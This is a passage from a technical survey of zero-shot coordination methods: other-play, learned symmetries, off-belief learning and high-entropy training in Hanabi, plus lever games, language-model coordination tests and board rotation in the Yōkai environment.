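| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 87.2%, 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 | 39.4%, 33.3% |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 | 30.8%, 24.6% |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56%, 0.22% |

Averaging would not change a fully equivariant network. It improved the other-play agents by more than a point, so training with random recolourings had not made them fully neutral, as suspected. But the gain was small, and even with averaging they remained more than seven points below their self-play score of 23.93. Some of the remaining gap may come from the 110 colourings outside the set, and some from conventions that don't depend on a particular colour, which averaging preserves.

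Going from 5 to 10 colourings did not help the SAD agents, which still had by far the lowest cross-play score. If an agent behaves very differently under each colouring, the average of those behaviours is close to random play, which is neutral but not useful. Agents trained from the start with the smaller set of recolourings did slightly better than ordinary other-play agents once their outputs were averaged. They scored 15.45 with 5 colourings and 16.08 with 10.

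### Learning symmetries from the score

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) broadens the definition of symmetry to include any relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score as well, even if the relabelling changes the rules of the game.

A game about a pet illustrates this. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points for a cat and 11 for a dog, and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on, which scores 0.01 points, or off, which scores nothing. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier and let Bob see the animal, or end the game and score 1 point.

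The code "on means dog, off means cat" and its reverse each score 10.505 on average. If Alice uses one and Bob the other, they average −9.995. Swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other, but it is not a symmetry of the game, because switching the light on gives a slightly higher reward. Ordinary other-play therefore has nothing to relabel and reduces to self-play. The swap keeps the expected score the same, so it is an expected return symmetry. If other-play uses it, each code averages only 0.255, whereas removing the barrier scores 5.5 with any sensible partner.

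If a policy never uses two of its actions, exchanging them leaves its score unchanged, however different they are, so the exchange would wrongly count as a symmetry. Muglich and colleagues therefore define the symmetries on policies that try every action and choose those with a higher expected return more often. Exchanging a bad action with a worse one then lowers the score.

In Hanabi the method learns its symmetries in four steps:

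1. Train six self-play policies with different seeds and freeze them.
2. Choose two of the 20 actions to exchange. Train a translator for the observations, so that the frozen policies still score well when they play through the translator with those two actions exchanged.
3. Repeat this for 64 randomly chosen exchanges out of the 190 possible ones, and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score. A second round also rewards relabellings that still work in combination and that cancel out when applied twice.
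4. Train new agents with other-play, using the 11 learned relabellings in place of the 120 recolourings.

A learned relabelling can swap any two actions, so it might swap a colour hint with a rank hint, which recolouring never does. It can therefore pair an agent with partners whose conventions differ in more than colour.

Muglich and colleagues compared three groups of five agents based on independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent adjusts its policy using its own observations. Each agent was the best of five trained policies. The agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play with no relabelling, 8.61 with all 120 recolourings, and 21.64 with the 11 learned relabellings. Self-play scores stayed between 23.7 and 24.1. Recolouring helped much less here than it had with SAD, so its effect depends heavily on the learning method.

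The learned relabellings are only approximate. Applying one to six policies that were not used to learn the relabellings lowered the average score from 24.04 to 23.32, and applying three in a row lowered it to 20.94. Agents trained with learned relabellings also still used conventions. The one with the best cross-play score used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with recolourings. The gain seems to have come at least partly from separate runs arriving at compatible conventions.

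### Off-belief learning

An arbitrary code works only if the receiver infers more from a hint than its literal content. Off-belief learning removes the reason to make that inference. At every turn, the agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but plans assuming that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from then on. At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random.

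Suppose a player learns from a hint that a card is green, and that, given everything in view, a green card in that position is playable with probability 0.3. A partner who hints at random is equally likely to give this hint whether or not the card is playable, so the probability stays at 0.3. But if the partner is four times as likely to give the hint when the card is playable, the odds become 0.3 × 4 to 0.7 × 1, and the probability rises to about 0.63. First-level agents never update on a partner's choice of hint in this way. A receiver therefore has no reason to connect "colour 5" with discarding, and a hinter that expects such a receiver has no reason to use "colour 5" to signal a discard.

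Hints remain useful because the future partner will act sensibly on what they literally reveal. If agents trained against a random partner instead, that partner would waste any information it received. In a version of the pet game with a reward of 10 for either animal, agents trained to respond to a random partner ended the game for 1 point, while off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5.

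To apply this to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first train a network to predict a player's hidden cards from the history, assuming π₀ produced that history. At each turn of training, they draw a possible hand from these predictions and simulate the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand. The agent learns from the simulated result instead of the real episode. The partner's hints in that episode may have come to carry extra meaning, but the drawn hand reflects only what π₀ would have revealed.

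Repeating the procedure produces a second-level agent, which interprets past actions as if first-level agents had taken them. Since first-level agents tend to share useful facts, the second-level agent can infer that a hinted card is probably worth playing. This brings back conventions, but every run derives them from the same starting point. Hu and colleagues prove that in games where players take turns, a given π₀ leads to only one π₁, once the designer has fixed how strongly the policy favours better actions.

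They trained five runs at each level, and five other-play runs with the same network. They also tested the agents with the colour-hinting agent described above, with a rank-hinting agent and with an agent trained to imitate people's games from an online platform:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the rank-hinting agent | With the colour-hinting agent | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
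| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The first level suggests that a team can score about 21 points using literal information alone. Agents at this level knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. The inferences added by the next three levels raise the score by about three points, with little loss in cross-play.

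Other-play did better only when paired with the rank-hinting agent, which was one of the five other-play runs. When paired with the agent that imitates people, the fourth level scored nearly twice as much as other-play. Human players may well have more in common with agents that reason from the literal content of hints than with agents whose conventions are only neutral between colours.

The method doesn't require a list of symmetries, but it relies on players taking turns. If they all choose once, at the same time, the method has no past actions to reinterpret and reduces to self-play. A designer can put the choices in an artificial order and hide the first player's choice from the second, but the order may affect the result.

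### High-entropy training

The last method changes only the coefficient α in ordinary self-play, which sets the strength of entropy regularisation, a reward for keeping probabilities spread out. Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy is equivariant under every symmetry of the game, including any the designer doesn't know about.

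The policy is equivariant because training has only one end point. The game is the same after relabelling, so if a policy is an end point, every relabelled version of it is too. Since there is only one end point, these versions must all be the same policy. There is only one because a strong enough entropy reward stops early leads from growing, as in the lever games.

The proof covers an idealised case, where each possible history has its own set of scores and training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered training with noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now state the claim as a conjecture. The evidence for neural networks is experimental.

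Policies trained this way are too random to play well, so after training the agent always takes its most probable action. At the resting point, an action's score is its expected return divided by α, minus an amount that is the same for all actions. The most probable action therefore has the highest expected return, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

Forkel and colleagues applied this to independent PPO in Hanabi, with no relabelling transform. They trained four runs for each setting, or five in the five-player game:

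| Players | Low entropy (α = 0.01), self-play and cross-play | High entropy, self-play and cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51, 15.45 | 24.48, 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76, 3.57 | 24.48, 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59, 0.31 | 24.34, 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09, 0.32 | 23.32, 21.27 |

The high setting was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. The two-player cross-play score was slightly above the 24.30 that their own version of off-belief learning reached after six levels. A two-player run took over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning. Using a network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59, compared with 23.73 in self-play.

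These agents still score well above the 21 points available from literal information, so they presumably still use conventions, but separate runs now arrive at nearly the same ones. Recolouring can't make runs agree on rules such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", because it acts only on differences between colours. Agents trained with different values of α were also almost perfectly compatible, as long as the values were high and close together. But these tests paired the agents only with others trained by the same method, so they don't show how well such agents would play with people.

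The result also depends on λ, which sets how far the agent relies on the critic, a second network that estimates future rewards during training. The main results used λ = 0.9. With λ = 0.8 and the same high entropy, cross-play fell to 16.18 while self-play stayed at 24.51. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic with errors that favour some labels over others can push the agent into breaking symmetries. With λ = 1, self-play and cross-play both fell to 14.96. The low-entropy baseline is also uncertain, since another set of four runs with the same α and λ scored 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45.

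Strong entropy can also prevent agents from finding a good solution. In another version of the pet game, either animal is worth 10 and removing the barrier costs 3. High-entropy training finds the best policy that favours neither code, which is to remove the barrier and earn 7. If the barrier costs 8, removing it is still the best such policy and earns 2. But Bob plays too randomly during training to use what he sees reliably, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yōkai, the gap closed only when the entropy was too high for the agents to learn effectively.

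### Recolouring the training partners

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners who may have firm conventions of their own, which it has to recognise. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) use the same recolourings for this purpose in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*.

The learning agent trains with a pool of partners whose own training is already finished. In each episode, the program draws a partner and a random recolouring, which it applies only to the learner. To the learner, this is the same as recolouring the partner. A partner that uses colour 5 to mean "discard your first card" will seem to use colour 2 in one episode and colour 4 in another, so one partner can supply up to 120 versions of its code. The partner doesn't learn, so its code stays fixed, and the learner must either work out during the episode which version it is facing or play in a way that doesn't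 depend on it.

The benefit should be larger when the partners' behaviour depends on particular colours. Hammond and colleagues measure this by recolouring one member of a pair and recording how much the pair's score changes. The change was much larger for agents trained with SAD or independent Q-learning than for those trained with other-play or off-belief learning. They therefore used the first two kinds as training partners and tested the learner with agents of the same kind that it had not met:

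| Training partners | SAD, without and with recolouring | Independent Q-learning, without and with recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15, 9.12 | 11.52, 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09, 15.40 | 15.04, 16.08 |
| All but 2 | 14.69, 16.34 | 15.34, 15.95 |

All the improvements were statistically significant, but recolouring a single SAD partner helped less than having more partners. One agent in 120 colour schemes still has only one set of habits about ranks and card positions, while six agents differ in those too. Recolouring made no significant difference with training partners from other-play, which already behaved much the same under any colouring (19.27 without recolouring, 19.39 with it).

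Learners trained with recoloured SAD or Q-learning partners gave fewer colour hints, since they could not predict how a new partner would react, and relied more on other hints, such as ranks. This helped them play with other-play agents: learners trained with six SAD partners scored 17.72, compared with 15.69 without recolouring. But learners trained with recoloured SAD partners did significantly worse with off-belief agents than those trained without recolouring. Off-belief agents take colour hints literally and know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play from explicit hints, so they miss information they need when a partner avoids naming colours.

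## Repeated lever games: conventions that relabelling leaves in place

In the one-shot lever game, other-play leaves the agents with one best choice, the odd lever. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a second round can bring back incompatible conventions. In their two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers in each round. They earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first.

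Nothing distinguishes the levers, so other-play agents can only choose at random in the first round. They match half the time, which is worth ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0 on average. The best second move depends on the result:

- **After a miss**, the players are on different levers, and exactly one of them has to change. Nothing determines which one, because the players are interchangeable too. If each stays with probability p, exactly one changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. The best they can do is toss a coin each, which is worth 0.
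- **After a match**, they have found a lever in common. They can both repeat it or both switch to the only other lever. Either way they match for certain and earn 1.

This gives two policies, "repeat" and "switch", that differ only in what they do after a match. With its own kind, each earns

0 + ½·1 + ½·0 = ½

If one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and they earn

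0 + ½·(−1) + ½·0 = −½

Players who chose at random in both rounds would average 0, so a mixed pair does worse than a pair with no plan.

### Why relabelling can't turn "repeat" into "switch"

Each agent keeps the same relabelling for the whole episode. If the relabelling swaps the names of the two levers for one agent, a policy of pulling lever 1 twice becomes pulling lever 2 twice, so the agent still repeats. A policy of pulling lever 1 and then lever 2 becomes pulling 2 and then 1, so the agent still switches. Both policies, repeating and switching, therefore get the full value of ½ under other-play, and training never pairs one with the other.

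After a match, the agents in effect face a new lever game with two options, "same" and "other", which relabelling does not affect. If both agents repeat with probability r, the second round is worth (2r − 1)² on average after a match. This value is lowest at r = ½ and rises in both directions, so a random preference for either option grows during training, as it did for individual levers under self-play. The random seed determines which option the agents settle on. Similar ties arise in Yōkai between kinds of place on the board.

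A relabelling that swapped the levers only in the second round would turn "repeat" into "switch". The usual definition of a symmetry excludes such a relabelling, because a symmetry must give each action one new name for the whole game. Harsanyi and Selten's older theory of equilibrium selection can allow it, since their formalism treats a player's actions in each situation as a separate set. Treutlein and colleagues use a ten-lever version of the game to explain why allowing it goes too far.

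With ten levers, "switch" is no longer a good plan, because two players who each pick at random from the other nine levers after a match will match again only a ninth of the time. "Repeat" is the only best policy, and its total value is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, which is negative because most first rounds end in a miss. But if the levers could get new names between rounds, the players could not use what they had learned and would have to choose at random again, for a total of −1.6. So the usual symmetries are too few to settle the two-lever game, and the older theory has so many that it rules out a sensible solution to the ten-lever game. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether some definition in between would avoid both problems.

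### The label-free coordination problem

The example undermines Hu and colleagues' argument that other-play is the best learning algorithm for designers to agree on, because that argument assumed a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues formalise the designers' choice of algorithm as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer trains on a separately relabelled copy of the game, and the goal is to find the algorithm that gives the highest average score when every designer uses it.

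They also extended other-play so that its symmetries can exchange the players. Without this change, the agents could learn that player 1 stays after a miss and player 2 moves, a convention that designers can't rely on unless they agree on which player is number 1.

Their theorem, stated informally, is that an algorithm which sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes learns "switch" fully satisfies the definition of other-play but isn't optimal for the label-free problem. Every run reaches the highest possible value of the other-play objective, ½. But the designers' runs are independent, and if a fraction r of runs learn "repeat", the average score between designers is

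½(2r − 1)²

This equals ½ only if all runs learn the same policy, and it is 0 if they divide evenly between the two classes. In the experiment, 50.94% of 320 policies trained with different seeds belonged to one class and 49.06% to the other. Ten of these policies averaged −0.03 in cross-play.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw, rather than a failure of optimisation, may explain the gap of more than eight points that remained in Hanabi when SAD was combined with other-play. Rules such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" survive recolouring much as "repeat" and "switch" survive relabelling. However, Hanabi's rival conventions are probably not exactly equal in value, so some runs may have stopped at a worse solution than others.

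### Agreeing on how to break the tie

Designers who can agree on a learning algorithm can also agree on how to choose among its solutions. They can use a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a number. Each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. The function must score a single policy highest, and that policy must be the same whichever labels a designer's copy of the game uses. For example, the function could measure how strongly the pulls in the two rounds agree, which would select "repeat".

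Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a function is optimal for the label-free problem, and that no designer can do better by switching to another method while the others use it. The average score between designers then equals the highest value of the other-play objective, which is ½ here.

To get a function that doesn't depend on knowing the game, they used a neural network with random weights and never trained it. The score of a policy is computed as follows:

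1. Play 2,048 episodes with the policy, drawing new relabellings for each episode.
2. Rewrite each episode without its labels. The first action to appear becomes 0, the next different action becomes 1, and an action that appears again keeps its number. A player who pulls the same lever twice gets "0, 0", whichever lever it was, and a player who changes levers gets "0, 1".
3. Feed the rewritten actions and the rewards into the random network, which outputs a number. Do this with the players in both orders.
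4. Average the numbers.

The designers all generate the network from the same random seed, so they all get the same network, with the same meaningless preferences.

For the test, Treutlein and colleagues divided the 320 policies into ten sets of 32, with each set standing for one designer. They repeated the procedure with 20 different random networks, and did the same for another game, the asymmetric lever game:

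| Policies each designer chooses from | Two-stage game, cross-play | Asymmetric game, cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

In the two-stage game, a designer gets the wrong policy only if every candidate is of the wrong kind. With eight candidates the chance of this is about 1 in 256, so the score is already at its maximum.

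Only 4 of the 20 networks preferred "repeat". With any of the other 16, all the designers would have chosen agents that abandon a lever as soon as it works. These agents would still score ½ with one another, but a person who joined the game would probably find their behaviour baffling.

### An agreement that the problem was meant to exclude

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider this a satisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because the aim was to find agents that can work together without an arbitrary prior agreement. A shared random network is such an agreement, made by the designers instead of the agents. It could still be practical in some settings, for instance if a central authority recommended one function for many problems. There may also be good reasons for a particular tie-break. Designers might favour "repeat" without having discussed it, for example, because it is arguably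 the simpler policy.

The asymmetric lever game shows that sometimes none of the tied policies is a sensible choice. It has three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise, even if both pull lever 3. In the last round, only the first player's choice matters. Lever 3 earns 1 and the others earn nothing.

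The last round needs no coordination, but it makes the two players different, so no symmetry of the game swaps them. Other-play agents can therefore learn which player switches levers after a miss. If player 1 stays and player 2 switches to player 1's lever, they are certain to match in the second round, whatever happened in the first. After a first-round miss, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The agents can earn it in four ways, because they can either repeat or switch after a match, and either player can be the one who moves after a miss. Training produced all four, in 43.75%, 20.94%, 19.38% and 15.94% of runs. In the most common, both players repeat after a match and player 2 moves after a miss. Agents from two designers average 1 if their policies differ in one of these rules, and 0 if the policies differ in both.

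The extra task gives no reason for either player to be the one who moves. Treutlein and colleagues would therefore prefer a policy that tosses coins after a miss, as in the two-stage game. If it also repeats after a match, it earns 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5 with any partner who does the same, well above the 0.90 that separate other-play runs averaged. But other-play does not select this policy, because it earns less than 2 in training, and a tie-breaking function can't select it either, because such a function chooses only among the policies that earn 2. No optimal solution to the label-free problem can include it, because the problem rewards designers for agreeing on who moves, even if the agreement is arbitrary.

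Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem itself needs changing. In their revised version, designers may agree on general ideas for a learning algorithm but may not share random seeds, parameters or code. Designers could presumably agree to prefer simpler policies, but not to use a particular random network. The researchers admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they don't define it formally.

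### Language models in a ten-round lever game

Language models are a natural way to test whether independently made agents share such general ideas. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* compares text agents, which read what has happened so far and choose one move at a time, with code agents, which write a program for both players before the game begins. Both kinds of agent had instructions to aim for good results with independently made partners.

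Its repeated lever game has five equal levers and ten rounds, and each player has a private numbering of the levers. The players earn 1 for each round in which they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Both players know that the numberings stay fixed for the game, but neither knows what they are. In effect, the researchers applied other-play's relabelling transform during the test.

Three simple plans serve as baselines for the results. Players who choose at random in every round earn 2 points on average. If they instead keep to a lever once they match, and after a miss each choose at random between the two levers just pulled, they have a ½ chance of matching in the round after a miss and earn about 8.4 on average. If they had also agreed which player switches to the other's lever after the first miss, they would average 0.2·10 + 0.8·9 = 9.2.

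The researchers tested two models as text agents, each playing with another copy of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24, and each failed to match even once in only 2% of games. Five models wrote programs, six each:

| Model | Both players from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.11 | 3.00 | 4.29 |
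| GPT-5.2 | 5.44 | 7.87 | 6.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.54 | 6.44 | 5.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 | 9.18 | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.53 | 4.00 | 5.15 |
| Average | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 |

On average, the programs did better with unfamiliar partners than with themselves, which reverses the usual gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was almost seven points.

The models' explanations of their programs suggest why. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that if both players move to the partner's lever after a miss, they only trade places. To prevent this, it wrote a rule that begins with lever 1 and, after a miss, moves only if the partner's lever has a higher number than the player's own. But each player has a private numbering and starts on the lever it calls 1, so after a miss each sees the partner on a higher number, and both move. Each then sees the partner on lever 1, which is lower, so both stay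 put for the rest of the game. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a simpler rule, which begins with lever 1 and always copies the partner's last move after a miss.

If the players begin on two different levers, P and Q, these rules lead to the following pulls:

| Round | Claude's rule with itself | DeepSeek's rule with itself | Claude's rule with DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q | P, Q | P, Q |
| 2 | Q, P | Q, P | Q, P |
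| 3 | Q, P | P, Q | Q, Q |
| 4 | Q, P | Q, P | Q, Q |

Two players who both use Claude's rule can match only if they happen to begin on the same lever, so they should fail completely in four games out of five. The measured rate of complete failure for Claude's programs was 79%. A player using Claude's rule and one using DeepSeek's match by the third round. Separate Claude programs scored 9.18 when paired with each other, almost exactly what a pair earns when one player stays and the other moves, so the programs presumably differed in this way.

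The failures come mostly from what players do after they choose different levers. Two identical players who follow a fixed rule can keep choosing different levers for the whole game. Treutlein and colleagues' agents avoid this by randomising their choices.

Under both rules, the models also stay with a lever once it has produced a match. No one had to arrange this between them, and it is the kind of general idea that Treutlein and colleagues hoped designers could share. But it is weaker evidence than it may appear, because with five levers, as with ten, repeating is the only way to be sure of another match. The game doesn't test whether the models would also repeat when switching is equally good.

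### When avoiding conventions goes too far

The instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped the models less in the lever game than in the game with the red arrow. It raised the average score between programs by different models only from 5.49 to 5.92, and it made results worse in another repeated game.

That game is a ten-round version of the pet game from the Hanabi section. In each round, Alice knows which of two levers is correct. She can show Bob a square or a circle without penalty, or reveal the lever for a penalty of 5. Bob earns 10 for the right lever and loses 10 for the wrong one. Any code is arbitrary in the first round, but a pair can learn from the early rounds what the shapes mean and then use them to avoid the penalty for revealing the lever.

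As text agents, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 95.80 and 82.71 out of 100 when paired with copies of themselves. With the instruction, both scored exactly 50 because they gave up points to reveal the lever in every round. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* notes that off-belief learning would have a similar weakness, since it ignores any code that has formed during play.

Code agents had the opposite problem. Without the instruction, they averaged 96.33 when one program controlled both players, but only 25.49 with programs by other models. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program in which the square meant the blue lever, because the description listed the square and the blue lever first. Gemini 3 Pro used alphabetical order, which made the circle mean blue. Grok's program ignored the history of the game, so it could not detect that its partner was using the reverse code.

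### Similar cards, dissimilar cards and invented codes

The same researchers tested language models on a hinting game from *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Two players, the hinter and the guesser, each have five cards, and both can see all ten. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one card from its own hand, and the guesser must then pick the target. Random play succeeds 28% of the time.

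People tend to hint with the card most like the target. They show the same card if they have it, and otherwise look for one with the same number or letter. People can also reason by exclusion. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the target were 1B, the hinter would show 1B. So if the hinter shows 3C, the target must be 2A, even though the two cards have nothing in common.

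Ma and colleagues trained agents on this game by self-play. With a standard network, the agents succeeded 85% of the time with their training partners and 27% of the time with strangers, about the same as chance. Other-play reached only 35% with either kind of partner. Another network used a mechanism called attention to compare each possible action directly with the cards in view. Its 20 runs fell into two groups. Agents in one group matched similar cards and succeeded in 77% of games with one another, while agents in the other matched dissimilar cards and succeeded in 71%. When agents from different groups played together, they almost always failed.

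This closely resembles the tie between "repeat" and "switch". Renaming the numbers and letters, in both hands and in the hint, does not change which cards are similar, so it cannot turn one policy into the other. Other-play agents could also use either policy and would then score far above 35%, so their low score probably reflects what a standard network can easily learn rather than a limit of the objective.

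People do not seem to have trouble choosing between the two. In the same study, ten students who had no chance to learn from each other's play succeeded in 75% of games, and agents that matched similar cards succeeded in 77% when guessing from the students' hints. A preference for similarity served as a tie-breaking function, though nobody had agreed on it beforehand.

Language models acting as text agents mostly share this preference. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) played preset situations with one another. They always gave the hint a person would give when it required an exact match, similarity or exclusion alone, and did so 94% of the time when it required similarity and exclusion together. They occasionally failed where people would be unlikely to. In one game the target was 1C, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its own 1C as the hint. Grok 4.1 Fast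 sorted the distinct cards in each hand, found that 1C came second in the hinter's, and picked the second card in its own, which was 2A.

Code agents routinely did this and scored poorly with one another. A program by GPT-5.4 sorted both hands, removed duplicates, and used the position of the hinted card to indicate the position of the target. When both players run this program, it always identifies the target if the hinter has at least as many different cards as the guesser. Matching similar cards can fail even then, because two cards may be equally similar to the hint. A model that writes both players' programs at once may therefore choose the position-based code, much as self-play does, even when the instructions say that the partner will be a stranger.

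Relabelling the numbers and letters would remove these codes, because the two players would sort the cards into different orders. It would not help a player who matches similar cards to understand one who matches dissimilar cards.

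## Yōkai: placing cards in a corner, and rotating the board to prevent it

The interchangeable options in the games so far were levers, colours and letters. In Yōkai they also include places on a board, because players move cards as well as giving hints. Yōkai is a cooperative board game by Julien Griffon in which players sort face-down cards by colour without talking. Ruhdorfer and colleagues turned it into the Yōkai Learning Environment, a program for training and testing agents. The boxed game has 16 cards in four colours, but ordinary training fails on it even in self-play, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend a version with nine cards in three colours.

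The nine cards, three of each colour, start face down as a 3×3 block in the middle of a 9×9 grid. Two players take turns, and each turn has four steps:

1. Look privately at one card.
2. Look privately at another card. The partner can see which cards the player looks at, but not their colours.
3. Move one card to another cell. All nine cards must still form a single connected group afterwards, and cards count as connected only if they touch along a side.
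4. Turn over a face-down hint card, or place a hint card that is already face up on one of the nine cards.

One of the four hint cards shows a single colour, and the other three show two colours each. A hint showing red and blue means that the card beneath it is red or blue, and the partner has to work out which. Nobody can look at or move that card again. A player may also place a hint on a card whose colour it doesn't show, by mistake or on purpose. In Hanabi, by contrast, the rules guarantee that every hint is literally true.

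The players win if the cards of each colour form a connected group when the game ends. The game ends once all four hints are on cards, which takes eight turns, four to turn the hints over and four to place them. A player can also end the game at the start of a turn instead of looking at a card.

### What stopping early is worth

The score for a win is

5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints face up but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

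Turning over a hint therefore costs three points, and placing it correctly costs another. If the players place each hint correctly on the turn after they reveal it, a win is worth the following:

| Turns played before stopping | Hints face down | Hints placed | Score for a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The players lose if they stop when the colours are not grouped. In the boxed game, as Yang (2024) describes it in *The Yokai Challenge*, a loss scores 0. For training, Ruhdorfer and colleagues replaced the 0 with a small penalty of one point for stopping early, one for each colour not grouped and one for each wrong hint. Without the penalty, agents could prefer losing to winning with many wrong hints, because such a win can score below 0.

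Players who stopped before the first turn would win only one game in 28 and average about 0.7 points, counting losses as 0. The three colours can be distributed over the nine cards in 1,680 ways, and every colour is already grouped in only 60 of them.

Good players stop in between, before they have seen all the cards. After four turns, each player has looked at no more than four of the nine cards, and even in a full game nobody can look at more than eight. They have to infer the rest from what their partner does. For example, if a player looks at a card and moves it next to one that both players know is blue, it is probably blue too. In a self-play game that Ruhdorfer and colleagues reproduce, one agent completed the last group on turn 7 by working out that a card under a red-and-blue hint had to be red. Its partner could then have ended the game, but placed the last hint instead, so the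 pair lost at least a point.

### The corner convention

Agents get few looks at the cards and lose points with every turn, so they benefit from making each move convey more. One way is to give positions on the board a meaning. In an example from Ruhdorfer and colleagues, both agents begin by looking at the same pair of cards, and one of those cards goes to the top-left corner.

At least on the first move, the corner has to be a cell beside the top-left card of the block, not the corner of the grid, because the moved card has to touch the others. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that their trained agents rarely, if ever, placed cards along the edge of the grid.

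Suppose a pair has developed this convention into a routine:

1. The first agent looks at the centre card and the card below it. The lower one is blue, and the agent moves it to the cell just above the block's top-left card.
2. The second agent looks at the same two cards on its own first turn. It learns that the card at the top left is blue, and it knows from training that this is where the pair will collect blue cards.
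3. From then on, both agents move blue cards to the top left and other cards elsewhere. When one of them moves a card to the top left, the other can treat it as blue without looking at it. If the card goes elsewhere, the other can rule out blue.

The routine saves looks at cards and may save a hint. It also prevents a problem Yang describes, in which each player collects green cards around a different green card, wasting some of the game's only eight moves.

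An agent from another training run may collect the first colour at the bottom right and use the top left for the second. If it plays with the first agent, it will misread the opening move. It may then mistake the colour of later cards at the top left, or start a second blue group on the other side of the block.

The top left corner is no better than the others in this game, so the agents probably settle on it by chance during training, as they do with a lever.

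Recolouring does not disrupt the routine, because the agents move the first colour they find to the top left, whichever colour it is. Suppose they find blue first, and the program shows blue cards as red to one agent and as green to the other. Both agents still collect the same cards at the top left. In Hanabi, "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card" still works after recolouring for the same reason. Recolouring does disrupt the rule "blue cards go to the top left", because the two agents would usually apply it to different cards.

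Ruhdorfer and colleagues present the corner convention as something agents might do, but they don't report how often trained agents did it. Adding rotation to recolouring more than doubled the cross-play score, which is indirect evidence that agents rely on positions on the board.

### One placement in two rotated views

Ruhdorfer and colleagues show each agent its own randomly rotated board to stop agents from using a particular corner. Each agent's rotation stays fixed throughout the episode, so the agent can still follow individual cards as they move.

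Number the rows 0 to 8 from the top and the columns 0 to 8 from the left, and write (r, c) for the cell in row r and column c. The starting block then fills rows 3 to 5 and columns 3 to 5. The three possible turns carry (r, c) to these cells:

- Clockwise quarter turn: (c, 8 − r)
- Half turn: (8 − r, 8 − c)
- Clockwise three-quarter turn: (8 − c, r)

For example, a clockwise quarter turn moves the grid's top-left cell, (0, 0), to the top-right cell, (0, 8). Its inverse is a clockwise three-quarter turn, because doing both returns every cell to where it began.

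Rotation is a symmetry of the game. Cards that touch before a rotation still touch after it, so the same groups count as connected and the corresponding moves are legal. The starting block covers the same nine cells in every rotation, and every arrangement of colours in it is equally likely.

Suppose the program has given the first agent a view turned clockwise by a quarter turn and the second agent a view turned by a half turn. The first agent follows the corner routine:

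1. In its own view, it looks at the centre card and the card below it, at (5, 4). It decides to move the lower card to (2, 3), just above the block's top-left card.
2. The program translates the target back to the real board with the inverse, which carries (r, c) to (8 − c, r). The target (2, 3) becomes (5, 2).
3. The program makes this move on the real board. There, the card the agent chose is at (4, 5), so it moves from the right side of the block to the cell just left of the block's bottom-left card.
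4. The program rotates the new position by a half turn for the second agent, which sees the card at (3, 6).

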